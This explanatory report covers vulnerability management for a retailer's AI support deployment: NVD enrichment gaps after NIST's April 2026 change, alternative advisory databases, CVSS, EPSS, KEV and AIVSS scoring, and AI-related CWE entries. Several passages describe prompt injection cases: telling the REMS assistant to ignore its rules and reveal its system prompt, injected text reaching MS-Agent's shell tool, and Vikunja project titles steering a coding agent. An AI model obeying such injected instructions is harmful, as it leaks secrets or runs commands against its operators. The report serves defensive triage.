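The next step is to compare the installed version with the affected range. The statement for CVE-2025-32434 covers versions before 2.6.0, so 2.5.1 is affected. This comparison is simple for a person but easy to get wrong in software. Some tools may not parse the suffix that PyTorch builds for NVIDIA chips can have, as in "2.5.1+cu121". A tool that compares versions as text will put 2.10 before 2.9. Linux distributions often fix a flaw in an old version without moving to the supplier's new one, so a version check can raise a false alarm.

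A product match may also be misleading, because the NVD lists not only the vulnerable application but also the operating systems and hardware it runs on. A search for an operating system can therefore return flaws in the application. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, had to correct for this when counting vulnerabilities by company.

Finally, the retailer checks whether the vulnerable code is present and whether an attacker can reach it, since a package may be installed on a machine where no program uses it. Here, the retailer needs to find out whether any program loads a PyTorch file that an outsider could have supplied or altered. If the retailer's model is in the safetensors format, which holds only numbers and their descriptions, the serving engine doesn't need the faulty function to read it. But a developer may still use that function to try out models from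 a public hub.

If nothing reaches the faulty code, the retailer can record that the listed flaw doesn't affect its product, and why, in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement that other tools can read. The retailer should still upgrade when convenient, because a later switch to a model in the older format would make the faulty code reachable.

### NIST's change of 15 April 2026

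This procedure depends on an analyst having written the applicability statement. Until 2024, one usually had. In February 2024, NIST's contract for enrichment lapsed and the work almost stopped. The new contractor's team was not fully trained until November. NIST had promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The Inspector General calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

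The analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, according to NIST. But submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

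On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich everything. It now gives priority to a record that meets at least one of three criteria:

- The flaw is in CISA's KEV catalogue, which lists vulnerabilities that attackers have used.
- The US federal government uses the software.
- The software is "critical" under Executive Order 14028.

Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) lists the types of critical software, which include operating systems, web browsers, container environments and remote access tools. A library can count too if such software includes it and needs it to work. None of the categories is specific to AI. PyTorch probably qualifies because federal agencies use it, but a small vector database may not. The retailer can't easily tell in advance, but it can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record, which NIST will schedule as resources allow.

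NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has provided one. The Inspector General found that nearly 80% of CNAs included scores as of August 2025, so most records still have one. The change removes an independent check on the scores that suppliers give their own products.

NIST used to re-analyse every record that was edited after enrichment, but now does so only if it knows that the edit materially affects its data. Suppose a supplier first reports that a flaw affects version 3, then later corrects the record to include version 2. If NIST doesn't notice the correction, a company using version 2 could search the NVD and wrongly conclude that it is safe. For its most important components, the retailer should compare the NVD's version range with the one in the CVE record.

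The backlog went into a category called "Not Scheduled". It consisted of about 29,000 unenriched records that entered the NVD before 1 March 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). None of these records was in the KEV catalogue at the time, because NIST had always given priority to flaws in that catalogue. New records that meet none of the criteria also go into "Not Scheduled".

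The NVD website shows this status as "Not Scheduled", but the programming interface still returns "Deferred", according to NIST's *Vulnerability Status*. A custom search tool that filters for "Not Scheduled" will therefore miss these records. Older statistics on deferred records can also mislead, because not all of those records lacked enrichment. In February 2026, 94,568 of the NVD's 332,207 records were deferred, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). Many of these were older records that NIST had already enriched, and in April it moved the ones it had deferred in 2025 to "Modified After Enrichment".

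NIST hopes that automation will eventually solve the problem. It is developing a console that will let suppliers add names to the CPE dictionary, which they now do by email. In August it asked the public how to modernise the NVD for an era of AI-powered research, as Poireault (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to the wider CVE system.

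### How many records now lack product data

The number of new records has grown even faster than NIST expected. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning. CVE.ICU's total for all of 2025 was 48,150. International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) reports that the NVD gained nearly 17,500 new entries in October, about four times as many as a year earlier.

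Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth in CVE records to AI-assisted searches for flaws. Some of it comes from GitHub and VulnCheck adding records for old vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). That forecast dates from June, and the actual total passed it in about three months.

*Two Months In* (Bos, 2026) covers 13,441 records published between 15 April and 15 June. NIST left 5,099 of them (38%) unscheduled. It analysed 6,759 of the rest and gave 6,755 a CPE statement, so about half of the records had no product data from NIST at the end of the period. Bos published the analysis on a site that offers enrichment as a service and therefore has an interest in making the gap look large, but anyone can check the counts against the NVD's public data. NIST will also have added some of the missing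 statements since then.

NIST enriched about 3,400 records a month in those two months, close to its average for 2025. If it kept up that rate in October, it would have enriched about a fifth of that month's new records.

The gap is smaller for major suppliers. Mosk studied early members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. Among flaws in their products published after early June, 71% had a CPE statement in the NVD on 10 September and 93% by 28 October. NIST seems to add the statements for these products eventually, but a company that relied on the NVD in September would have missed more than a quarter of the flaws. Federal agencies use these suppliers' software, so we can infer little from the figures about a Python package maintained by a few volunteers.

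Missing weakness types are easier to fill in than missing product names. When the NVD had no weakness type, Mosk used one from the CNA or CISA, which left only 5.8% of the records published between January 2024 and September 2026 without one. Government data has no similar fallback for product names, because CISA stopped writing CPE statements in December 2024.

### How a scanner can miss a vulnerable library

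Suppose vLLM's developers publish a CVE record for a serious flaw. The record enters the NVD with a description, a severity score from the CNA and a list of affected versions. If NIST decides that vLLM meets none of its criteria, it marks the record "Not Scheduled", and nobody writes an applicability statement.

That night, the retailer's scanner finds vLLM on the server, converts its name to CPE, and looks for records whose statements contain that name. The new record has no statement, so it can't match. The scanner reports no vulnerabilities in vLLM, just as it would if vLLM had none. A security expert quoted by Security Magazine expects NIST's change to significantly affect tools with this kind of hardcoded dependence on NVD data.

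The CVE record already listed the affected versions, but the scanner didn't read that part. Mosk dealt with the same problem by using the supplier and product names that CNAs provide, along with links to suppliers' own advisories. A scanner can do this too, but it will make more mistakes than with CPE because the names vary so much.

Delay is a smaller problem for the records that NIST does enrich. The median time to analysis fell from almost six days in April to just under two in June, according to Bos. But these medians leave out records that were still waiting, so the real delay is longer.

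The retailer can test its scanner by installing PyTorch 2.5.1 on an isolated machine. If the scanner doesn't report CVE-2025-32434, something is wrong with its data or its matching. Passing this test doesn't show that the scanner can handle unenriched records. To test that, the retailer needs to find a "Not Scheduled" record for a package it can safely install, and see whether the scanner reports the record. It should also ask the supplier which databases the scanner uses and what the scanner does when a record has no CPE.

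### Parts of an AI system that a product search misses

Even with complete NVD data, a lookup works only for components that have a recognisable name and version. Much of an AI system doesn't.

Python packages for AI change quickly, and developers often install a version from source code to get a new feature. Such a build may have no release number to compare with the range of affected versions. Projects may also be split into several packages. LangChain's code is spread across packages such as langchain-core and langchain-community, each with its own version number, so a record that names only "LangChain" may not show which package contains the flaw. The retailer should record the exact package names and, for anything built from source, the commit, which identifies one state of the code.

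Copied code is harder to spot. Pillow, a widely used Python image library, included a copy of the image decoder libwebp that contained CVE-2023-4863. Pillow replaced the copy in version 10.0.1. A scanner working from an SBOM that listed Pillow but not libwebp would not have looked up flaws in libwebp. Developers also paste functions from other projects into their own code, and some models on public hubs come with Python files that run when the model loads. Package managers don't track this code.

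AI assistants now create throwaway applications whose flaws never reach a CVE registry, according to Help Net Security. It recommends tracking these applications with AI bills of materials and monitoring of running systems. With an inventory, the retailer would know that such an application exists, but it would still have to review the code to find flaws.

Containers package an application with the libraries and system files it needs. The container for the retailer's serving engine may hold hundreds of components, including a small Linux system, Python packages, and NVIDIA's software for graphics chips. Some scanners check only what the Linux package manager installed and miss programs copied in by hand. If the retailer scans the container image labelled "latest" on Monday and the supplier replaces it on Tuesday, new servers will run a version that the retailer hasn't scanned. The retailer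 can avoid this by referring to each image by its digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents.

A model file usually has no product name. It may be called "model.safetensors", like thousands of others, and the CPE dictionary is unlikely to have an entry for it. PURL has a format for models on Hugging Face that combines the model's name with a commit. In an inventory, this shows exactly which file the retailer has, but it rarely helps to find vulnerabilities because few CVE records concern models. The retailer should also store a cryptographic hash of the file, so that if researchers discover that someone tampered with a model, the retailer can check whether it has the altered copy.

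A product search can't cover the hosted backup model either, but the inventory should still list it, with the supplier's security contact in place of a CPE name.

### Other databases that fill the gaps

The problems at the NVD have already led many specialists to turn to other sources. The Inspector General surveyed people who had signed an open letter complaining about the backlog. Three quarters said they relied on the NVD less than before, but 80% agreed that it still provided unique data. The second figure is more striking because the respondents were already critics of the NVD.

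CISA's Vulnrichment programme adds severity scores, weakness types and references to CVE records, along with a decision category that helps organisations judge how urgently to act. It would fill in most of what an unscheduled record lacks, but not the CPE statement. It therefore helps the retailer assess a flaw it has already found, but a scanner that depends on CPE would still miss the flaw.

For Python packages, OSV and the GitHub Advisory Database are usually better places to start than the NVD. OSV, which Google launched in 2021, covers open-source software. Users can search it by package name and version, by PURL or by commit, so the retailer can query it directly from its SBOM. GitHub's database also lists flaws by package name. GitHub staff review some of the entries, while others are copied automatically from the NVD without review. GitHub does not send developers alerts based on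 the unreviewed copies.

Mosk compared several sources with 176,384 CVE records published between January 2024 and October 2026. GitHub's database contained 118,458 of them (67%) and OSV contained 73,861 (42%). OSV's lower figure is expected because it leaves out commercial products. GitHub's higher figure means less if many of its entries are unchecked copies.

Neither source is complete for open-source AI software. *CAPE* (2026), which proposes a system for ranking vulnerabilities, describes a CVE in the AI agent OpenClaw that had no OSV record. The sources also aren't independent. GitHub exports its advisories in OSV's format, and most downstream databases copy that export, according to *Never Emitted*. If GitHub gives the wrong version range, several databases may repeat the error, and the retailer could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

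The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the European Vulnerability Database, which gives each flaw its own identifier and links it to the corresponding CVE. Because the database builds on CVE data, it seldom lists a flaw that is missing from the CVE list, but it would be a useful alternative if the NVD were unavailable. According to Help Net Security, ENISA is also taking on a larger role in the CVE Program and was becoming a top-level Root in April 2026.

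Supplier advisories are often the earliest and most detailed source. They may explain which settings expose a flaw, or offer a workaround for customers who can't upgrade yet. But each supplier has its own format, and many advisories are ordinary web pages that a scanner can't read. Following them by hand is realistic for perhaps a dozen components.

| Source | What it adds | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
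| Vulnrichment | Severity, weakness type, references and urgency | No CPE statements since December 2024 |
| OSV | Affected versions by package or commit | Open-source software only, with some records missing |
| GitHub Advisory Database | Reviewed advisories by package name | Many entries are unchecked copies |
| European Vulnerability Database | A separate European service with its own identifiers | Builds on CVE data, so it shares most of the same gaps |
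| Supplier advisories | Early notice, affected settings and workarounds | Different formats, and often no machine-readable version |

A sensible routine for the example deployment is to check every Python package against OSV and GitHub using PURLs, and to check the operating system, database and other products against the NVD. The retailer then also searches the NVD by keyword for its most exposed components, to catch records without a CPE statement.

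Searching several databases produces duplicates, because the same flaw may have a CVE identifier, a GitHub identifier and an OSV entry. *CAPE* merges results that share a package, version and CVE, and keeps different CVEs in one package separate. The retailer can do the same in a spreadsheet, with a column for the databases that listed each flaw. If only GitHub lists a flaw in vLLM, for example, the retailer knows its CPE-based scanner would have missed it.

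## Deciding which listed flaws to fix first

After searching several databases, the retailer may have dozens of confirmed flaws and time to fix only a few this week. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out at the CVE Program's July forum that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should deal with it first.

Four public signals can help:

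- CVSS rates the technical severity of a flaw from 0 to 10.
- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days.
- CISA's KEV catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used.
- Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that ends in an action, such as fixing the flaw at once or waiting for the next regular update.

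### How CVSS turns a flaw into a number

On 11 November 2026 VulnCheck published CVE-2026-126767, a prompt injection flaw in REMS, a monitoring product with a chat assistant. A logged-in user can tell the assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that control its behaviour. Common Weakness Enumeration's page on this type of weakness, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, contains the full record, which includes a string of abbreviations, starting with `AV:N/AC:L`, that summarises the flaw for CVSS version 3.1.

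FIRST, the association of security response teams that owns CVSS, defines the eight metrics in the string and the number that each value contributes:

| Metric | Value | Meaning for this flaw | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | The attacker can be anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | The attacker can expect repeatable success | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | Low | The attacker needs an ordinary account | 0.62 |
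| User interaction (UI) | None | Nobody else has to do anything | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Unchanged | The damage stays under the same access control | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | Low | Some restricted information leaks | 0.22 |
| Integrity (I) | None | The attacker can't change any data | 0 |
| Availability (A) | None | The service keeps running | 0 |

The last three metrics determine the impact, and the first four determine how easy the flaw is to exploit:

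Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)] = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84

The sum is 4.25. CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the base score is 4.3, which FIRST rates as Medium.

A FIRST working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte to adjust the formula's constants until the scores roughly matched those levels. The constants aren't based on measurements of damage. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, so a difference between 6.8 and 7.2 means little, even though the first score is Medium and the second is High.

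A base score describes a product in general, under a reasonable worst case. FIRST expects each organisation to adjust the score for its own setup by replacing some of the values. Suppose the retailer's assistant had the same flaw, and a developer had put the database administrator's password in the hidden prompt. FIRST gives the theft of an administrator's password as an example of a High loss of confidentiality, so the confidentiality value rises from 0.22 to 0.56. This raises the impact to 3.60 and the score to 6.5.

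If anyone could chat without logging in but the prompt held no password, the score would be 5.3. If the prompt also held a password, the score would be 7.5, which is High.

### What the score leaves out

CVSS has no metric for how often an attack succeeds. Attack complexity can only be Low or High, but a language model may reveal its prompt on one attempt and refuse on the next. The REMS flaw would probably get the same 4.3 whether the attack worked 90 times in 100 or 30. The retailer can find the rate only by testing the attack repeatedly. A low rate gives little protection if an attacker can keep trying for free.

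The score also doesn't directly record which tools a model can call. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes CVE-2026-2256, a flaw in a framework for building AI agents. Text from a chat or a web page could reach a tool that runs operating-system commands, so an attacker could run any command on the machine. The flaw has a score of 9.8, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical MS-Agent Vulnerability Allows Full System Takeover via AI Prompt Injection*. In both products the attacker only has to supply text, and most of the difference in severity comes from what the software can do with that text.

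The CNA that scores a flaw in a framework can account for the tools that come with the framework, but not for tools that customers add. It also can't account for the data a customer connects to an assistant, which could be a public returns policy or every shopper's address.

News of real attacks also cannot raise a CVSS 3.1 score above its base value. The optional adjustments for exploit code, available fixes and confidence in the report all multiply the score by 1 or less. The REMS flaw has public proof-of-concept code, which carries a multiplier of 0.94. If the retailer enters this fact, the score falls from 4.3 to 4.1, because a blank field is scored as if reliable exploit code exists.

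### How far scorers disagree

Two competent people can score the same flaw differently. When NIST still routinely added its own score to a CNA's, the NVD compared the two metric by metric. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) covers 32 flaws, mostly or entirely in AI software given HiddenLayer's specialism. NIST and HiddenLayer agreed on 237 of 256 metric values, or 92.6%. Agreement was 82.5% for Wordfence, which secures WordPress websites (NVD, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Wordfence as of 04/09/2026*, 2026), and 73.2% for Zscaler, a network security company (NVD, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025*, 2025).

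These percentages make the agreement look better than it is, because each flaw has eight values and one difference is enough to change the score. For Zscaler, there were 60 differences across 28 flaws, an average of more than two each. Wordfence and NIST disagreed about whether CVE-2019-25212 lets an attacker change data and stop the service. The formula gives 4.9 with Wordfence's values and 7.2 with NIST's, so a company that fixes only flaws scored 7.0 or above would fix this one only if it used NIST's score.

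A flaw's score also depends on the version of CVSS. One CNA, VulDB, scored a prompt injection flaw in the coding tool DeepSeek-Reasonix at 5.3 under version 4.0, 6.3 under version 3.1 and 7.5 under version 2.0. The retailer should record the version and the full string with each score, and avoid ranking scores from different versions in one list.

### How few flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, according to the latest figure, which comes from Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). The article reports data from VulnCheck in November. Since January, VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities, while CNAs had published more than 100,000 new flaws.

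The 1.4% is a ratio between two different groups, because some of the flaws that attackers started using in 2026 date from earlier years. Attackers may also start using many of this year's flaws later. The ratio for the first half of the year was also 1.4%, down from 1.9% a year before, according to *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (VulnCheck, 2026). But *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) shows that the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% on the previous six months, to 495. The ratio fell because the number of published flaws rose by 45%. Security teams therefore had more urgent flaws to fix, and these were harder to find among all the others.

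The share also depends on what counts as exploitation. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence that attackers exploit around 12,000 vulnerabilities every month. That is nearly 4% of the roughly 318,000 CVEs that EPSS covered by June 2026. Most of the 12,000 are presumably old flaws that attackers keep trying to exploit.

Severity is a weak guide to which flaws attackers will exploit. Heaton (2026), in *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, compared 400,837 vulnerabilities with a list of 1,733 that attackers had used. Of the 54,012 flaws that scored 9.0 or more, 626 (1.2%) were on the list. That is almost three times the rate for all vulnerabilities, so the score is somewhat informative. But 188 of the exploited flaws scored below 7.0. More may have scored below 7.0 when first published, because Heaton used current scores and organisations often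 raise scores after publication.

Flaws with modest severity scores can still be useful to attackers. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to observe attacks. Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026) reports that, between January and November, attackers used 127 flaws on these machines to look for passwords and access keys. Only 6% of the flaws were rated Medium, but those accounted for 23% of the attempts. Many of the Medium flaws let an attacker read a file without running any code.

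Since May, these attackers have also looked for keys to AI services, most often OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The retailer's application holds one of these keys for its hosted backup model, so a flaw that only exposes a configuration file could let an attacker run up charges on the retailer's account.

### What EPSS, KEV and SSVC add

EPSS is a statistical model that estimates how likely each published CVE is to be exploited within 30 days. GitHub (2024) gives the example of a flaw with a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile. The score is the probability of exploitation, and the percentile means that 95% of other flaws have a lower probability. The retailer should use the probability, because attackers exploit so few flaws that one can rank above most others and still be unlikely to be attacked.

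Version 5 of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security, which builds the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that the new version scored 0.633 on a test of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, up from 0.514 for the old one. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives about 0.025. By contrast, fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more covers over half of all published flaws, mostly ones that attackers will never use.

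Empirical Security tested its own product, but the product did much better than random guessing. The more important limitation is that EPSS estimates the probability of an attack on anyone, anywhere. The retailer's own risk could be higher or lower, depending on whether an attacker can reach its copy of the software and whether somebody is targeting the retailer in particular.

A KEV entry is stronger evidence than a forecast, but CISA's catalogue is far from complete. It gained 324 flaws in 2026 up to 27 November, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), while VulnCheck had added more than four times as many by the middle of that month. For the first half of the year, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 239 exploited flaws, about half as many as VulnCheck. Each organisation watches different systems and has its own standard of evidence.

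The gaps affect AI software. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. Attackers used two of them, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027, to break into Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. They stole credentials, installed programs that mine cryptocurrency, and tried to reach other machines. Neither flaw was in CISA's catalogue when Garrity wrote, so the retailer should also check VulnCheck's free list.

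SSVC replaces the single number with a few questions. For the REMS flaw, CISA answered that proof-of-concept code exists, that an attacker can't easily automate the attack, and that the attacker would gain only partial control. In CISA's version of the decision tree, an organisation then rates how important the affected system is to its work and to public well-being. This leads to one of four decisions: Track, Track*, Attend or Act. CISA's answers for REMS lead to Track or Track*, the two least urgent, however important the system is. A reader can see which answer led to the decision, which is difficult with a score of 4.3. But CISA's answers describe the product in general, so the retailer has to change them if its own setup is more dangerous.

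US government policy has moved in the same direction. In June, according to Clubic, CISA dropped its set deadlines for fixing flaws, and it now gives priority to flaws that attackers are using and to machines on the internet. Garrity says the new directive, BOD 26-04, recommends fixes in as little as three days, depending on whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how serious the technical impact is, and whether the system is publicly exposed.

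### Scoring designed for AI agents

Westcott (2026) says in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* that CVE-based methods were not built for AI agents and language models. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing an alternative called AIVSS. Its premise is that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw more dangerous. For example, an agent with a database flaw might read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

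AIVSS starts with a CVSS 4.0 score. The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors:

- whether it acts without human approval
- how powerful its tools are
- whether natural language controls its actions
- how much it relies on its surroundings to make decisions
- how much its behaviour varies
- how hard its decisions are to trace
- whether it has a lasting memory
- whether it can take on different identities
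- whether it works with other agents
- whether it can modify itself

The total determines how far the score moves towards 10:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if exploit code exists and 0.5 if neither is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

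The REMS flaw scores 5.3 under CVSS 4.0. Suppose the retailer's assistant has an equivalent flaw. The assistant gets 1 for natural language, since customers' messages lead directly to tool calls. It gets 0.5 for each of six other factors, including tools and human approval, and 0 for identity, other agents and self-modification. The total is 4, so the uplift is 4.7 × 0.4 × 0.97 = 1.82. With weak protections, the final score is 7.1, which is High.

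This captures something that CVSS misses. OWASP concludes that when the uplift is much larger than the original score, the assessor should restrict the agent's tools, memory or independence rather than concentrate on patching the flaw.

The arithmetic in AIVSS is less convincing. OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because the gap between 5 and 6 may not equal the gap between 9 and 10. But the method adds up ten ratings with the same problem, and it gives self-modification the same weight as access to powerful tools. OWASP also describes the CVSS score as a floor, yet strong protections would reduce the assistant's score to 4.8, below its CVSS score of 5.3.

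OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4. After the uplift, all ten score between 7.1 and 10.0, and seven are Critical. The examples use the default setting for protections, which is weak, so a team that keeps the defaults could also rate nearly every flaw as urgent.

AIVSS may also do little to reorder the flaws within one deployment. If all the flaws in the retailer's assistant get the same factor total and multipliers, each score moves the same fraction of the way towards 10, and the flaws stay in their CVSS order. AIVSS is more useful for comparing a flaw in this assistant with one in a more independent agent. It doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Variable behaviour always raises the score, even if it makes an attack fail most of the time.

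The current version is 0.8. OWASP calls the lowest mitigation factor provisional and plans to adjust it using data from real deployments. It is also working on an SSVC-style decision tree for AI agents, which may suit the problem better than another score. For now, the ten factors make a good checklist, but the retailer shouldn't use the final score to set deadlines.

### An ordering rule for the example deployment

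In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) argues that exploitation data, exposure and business impact should determine which flaws are fixed first. For an AI system, much of the business impact depends on what the model and the software around it are allowed to do. The retailer can therefore ask three questions about each flaw that affects its system.

**Are attackers using the flaw, or likely to?** The answer is yes if it is on CISA's or VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws, or if EPSS gives it at least a 10% chance of being exploited. Public exploit code is too common to be enough on its own. Flashpoint found it for 19% of the flaws it collected in the first half of 2026.

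**Can an outsider reach it?** An outsider's text can reach parts of an AI system that the outsider can't connect to directly. For example, a tool server with no internet connection is still reachable if a customer's message can influence what the model sends to it.

A flaw is more urgent if it would give an attacker serious permissions, such as the ability to run code, read passwords, keys or other customers' data, or use a tool that can move money.

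| Attackers using it, or likely to | Outsider can reach it | Serious permissions | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Three days |
| No | Yes | Yes | One week, or three days if exploit code is public |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Two weeks, after checking again that outsiders can't reach it |
| No | Yes | No | Next regular update |
| No | No | Yes or no | Next regular update |

Within a row, the retailer can fix the flaws with the highest CVSS scores first. The three-day limit follows CISA's directive, while the other deadlines and the 10% threshold are judgements that a company with more or fewer staff might change. The one-week deadline is short because attackers who want to exploit a new flaw often start within days, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. The median time from publication to known exploitation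 was 80 days in Garrity's data, but that median includes old flaws.

If the retailer's assistant had the REMS flaw and its hidden prompt contained nothing sensitive, the retailer could leave the fix until the next regular update. If the prompt contained a database password, the deadline would be three days, because exploit code is public. The retailer could reduce the danger the same afternoon by changing the password and keeping the new one out of the prompt.

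An agent with the MS-Agent flaw would also have a three-day deadline, but CERT/CC got no patch from the supplier. BeyondMachines recommends isolating the system and either switching off the command tool or allowing only approved commands. Any of these measures would meet the deadline.

The rule shouldn't delay easy fixes. At the CVE Program's forum, Chris Nims of Capital One said that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. If an upgrade takes ten minutes and the tests pass, the retailer can skip the questions.

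The retailer also needs to look for flaws that an attacker could combine. A leaked system prompt may be harmless by itself, but according to the REMS record, it helps an attacker write better prompt injections. If the same assistant has a second flaw that lets injected text open refund requests, the retailer should give both flaws the earlier of their two deadlines.

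## Using CWE to look for weaknesses nobody has reported yet

The retailer's own code has no CVE records, and a new product from a small supplier may have none because nobody has examined it closely. In both cases, a reviewer can use CWE as a list of mistakes to look for.

This works because developers keep making the same mistakes. MITRE's "stubborn weaknesses" are the types that have been in its Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), 41.5% of the entries in CISA's KEV catalogue map to these types. The figure comes from published products, so it doesn't measure how common the mistakes are in private code. Still, there is little reason to think a retailer's developers avoid mistakes that software companies make.

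Fixing a type of mistake also removes flaws that nobody has found. If the retailer changes every database query to a safe form, it doesn't need to predict which one an attacker would have found first.

Many organisations already use CWE through static analysis tools, which search source code for risky patterns without running it. Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, points out in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns* (2026) that this helps with bespoke software that never receives a CVE identifier. These tools typically trace data from an untrusted source, such as a web form, to a dangerous function, such as one that runs a database query. A tool can fail to trace data that passes through a model, so the retailer should configure it to treat model output as untrusted.

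### Levels of abstraction and the mapping rules

CWE arranges weaknesses in a tree, from broad themes to specific mistakes. The four examples below form one branch. "Neutralization" means making data harmless before another component interprets it, for example by flagging a quotation mark as ordinary text.

| Level | How specific it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A theme shared by every weakness beneath it | CWE-707: data isn't neutralized |
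| Class | Usually independent of any language or technology | CWE-74: special characters reach another component that interprets them |
| Base | Detailed enough to suggest how to detect and prevent the mistake | CWE-94: outside input becomes part of a program's code |
| Variant | Tied to a certain type of product, often a particular language or technology | CWE-95: outside input reaches a function, such as "eval", that runs text as code |

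A developer who hears that an application has CWE-95 (eval injection) can search the code for "eval", but CWE-707 (improper neutralization) is so broad that a developer learns very little from hearing that an application has it.

CWE also contains categories, which group related entries, and views, which present part of the catalogue for a particular purpose. Categories and views have CWE numbers even though they are not weaknesses.

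When a CNA maps a vulnerability to a weakness, it states which mistake caused the vulnerability. Each CWE entry is labelled Allowed, Allowed-with-Review, Discouraged or Prohibited for this purpose. Views and categories are Prohibited. For the category *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, MITRE gives "frequent misuse" as one reason for the label. Base entries are a preferred level for mapping, although an individual base entry can still be Discouraged.

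Summers says a common error is to map the result of an attack instead of its cause. If the assistant reveals another customer's address, "exposure of sensitive information" describes the result, but the cause may be that the tool server never checked whose order it was returning. Summers told Help Net Security that language models can make the same error, and that those trained on poor mappings reproduce them faster and at scale. If the retailer uses AI to classify its findings, a developer who knows the code should check the answers.

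### The AI view of April 2026

View 1448 was added in CWE 4.20 on 30 April 2026. It contains 17 weaknesses that were already in the catalogue, four of which are specific to AI. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* describes the view as useful to developers and to customers who want to hold a supplier to minimum expectations for secure code.

CWE-1039 covers systems that recognise images, audio or other complex data but don't properly handle input that someone has altered to make them recognise the wrong thing. The retailer's assistant doesn't process images. If the retailer later used an image model to approve refunds for damaged goods, a customer might alter a photo of an intact lamp so that the model classified it as broken.

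CWE-1426 applies when a product doesn't adequately check a generative model's output against its security, content or privacy policy. MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* gives the example of a graphical interface for ChatGPT that checked users' input but not the model's replies, which led to cross-site scripting. Developers may rely on input filters and the model's training because they overestimate how well these work. MITRE recommends running the model without special privileges and using separate software to monitor its output.

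CWE-1427 applies when a product builds a prompt in which the model can't tell outside text from the developer's instructions. One record in the Common Weakness Enumeration index concerns Vikunja, a task manager. Anyone who could edit a project could put instructions in its title, and the software copied the title into text that a coding agent treats as authoritative. The agent might then change a developer's files or run commands.

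CWE-1434 covers model settings that produce an unacceptably high rate of wrong or unexpected output. One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The retailer might raise it to make replies livelier and then find that the model looks up the wrong order more often. The definition gives no figure for an unacceptable rate, so the retailer has to set a limit for each task and test against it.

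The other 13 weaknesses occur in all kinds of software:

| Where they arise | Entries | Example in a support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and storing files | CWE-502 (deserialization of untrusted data), CWE-434 (dangerous uploads), CWE-22 (path traversal) | A model file runs a program when it loads, or an uploaded document's name makes the application overwrite a system file |
| Filling in templates | CWE-1336 (template injection) | The template software runs code that a customer typed |
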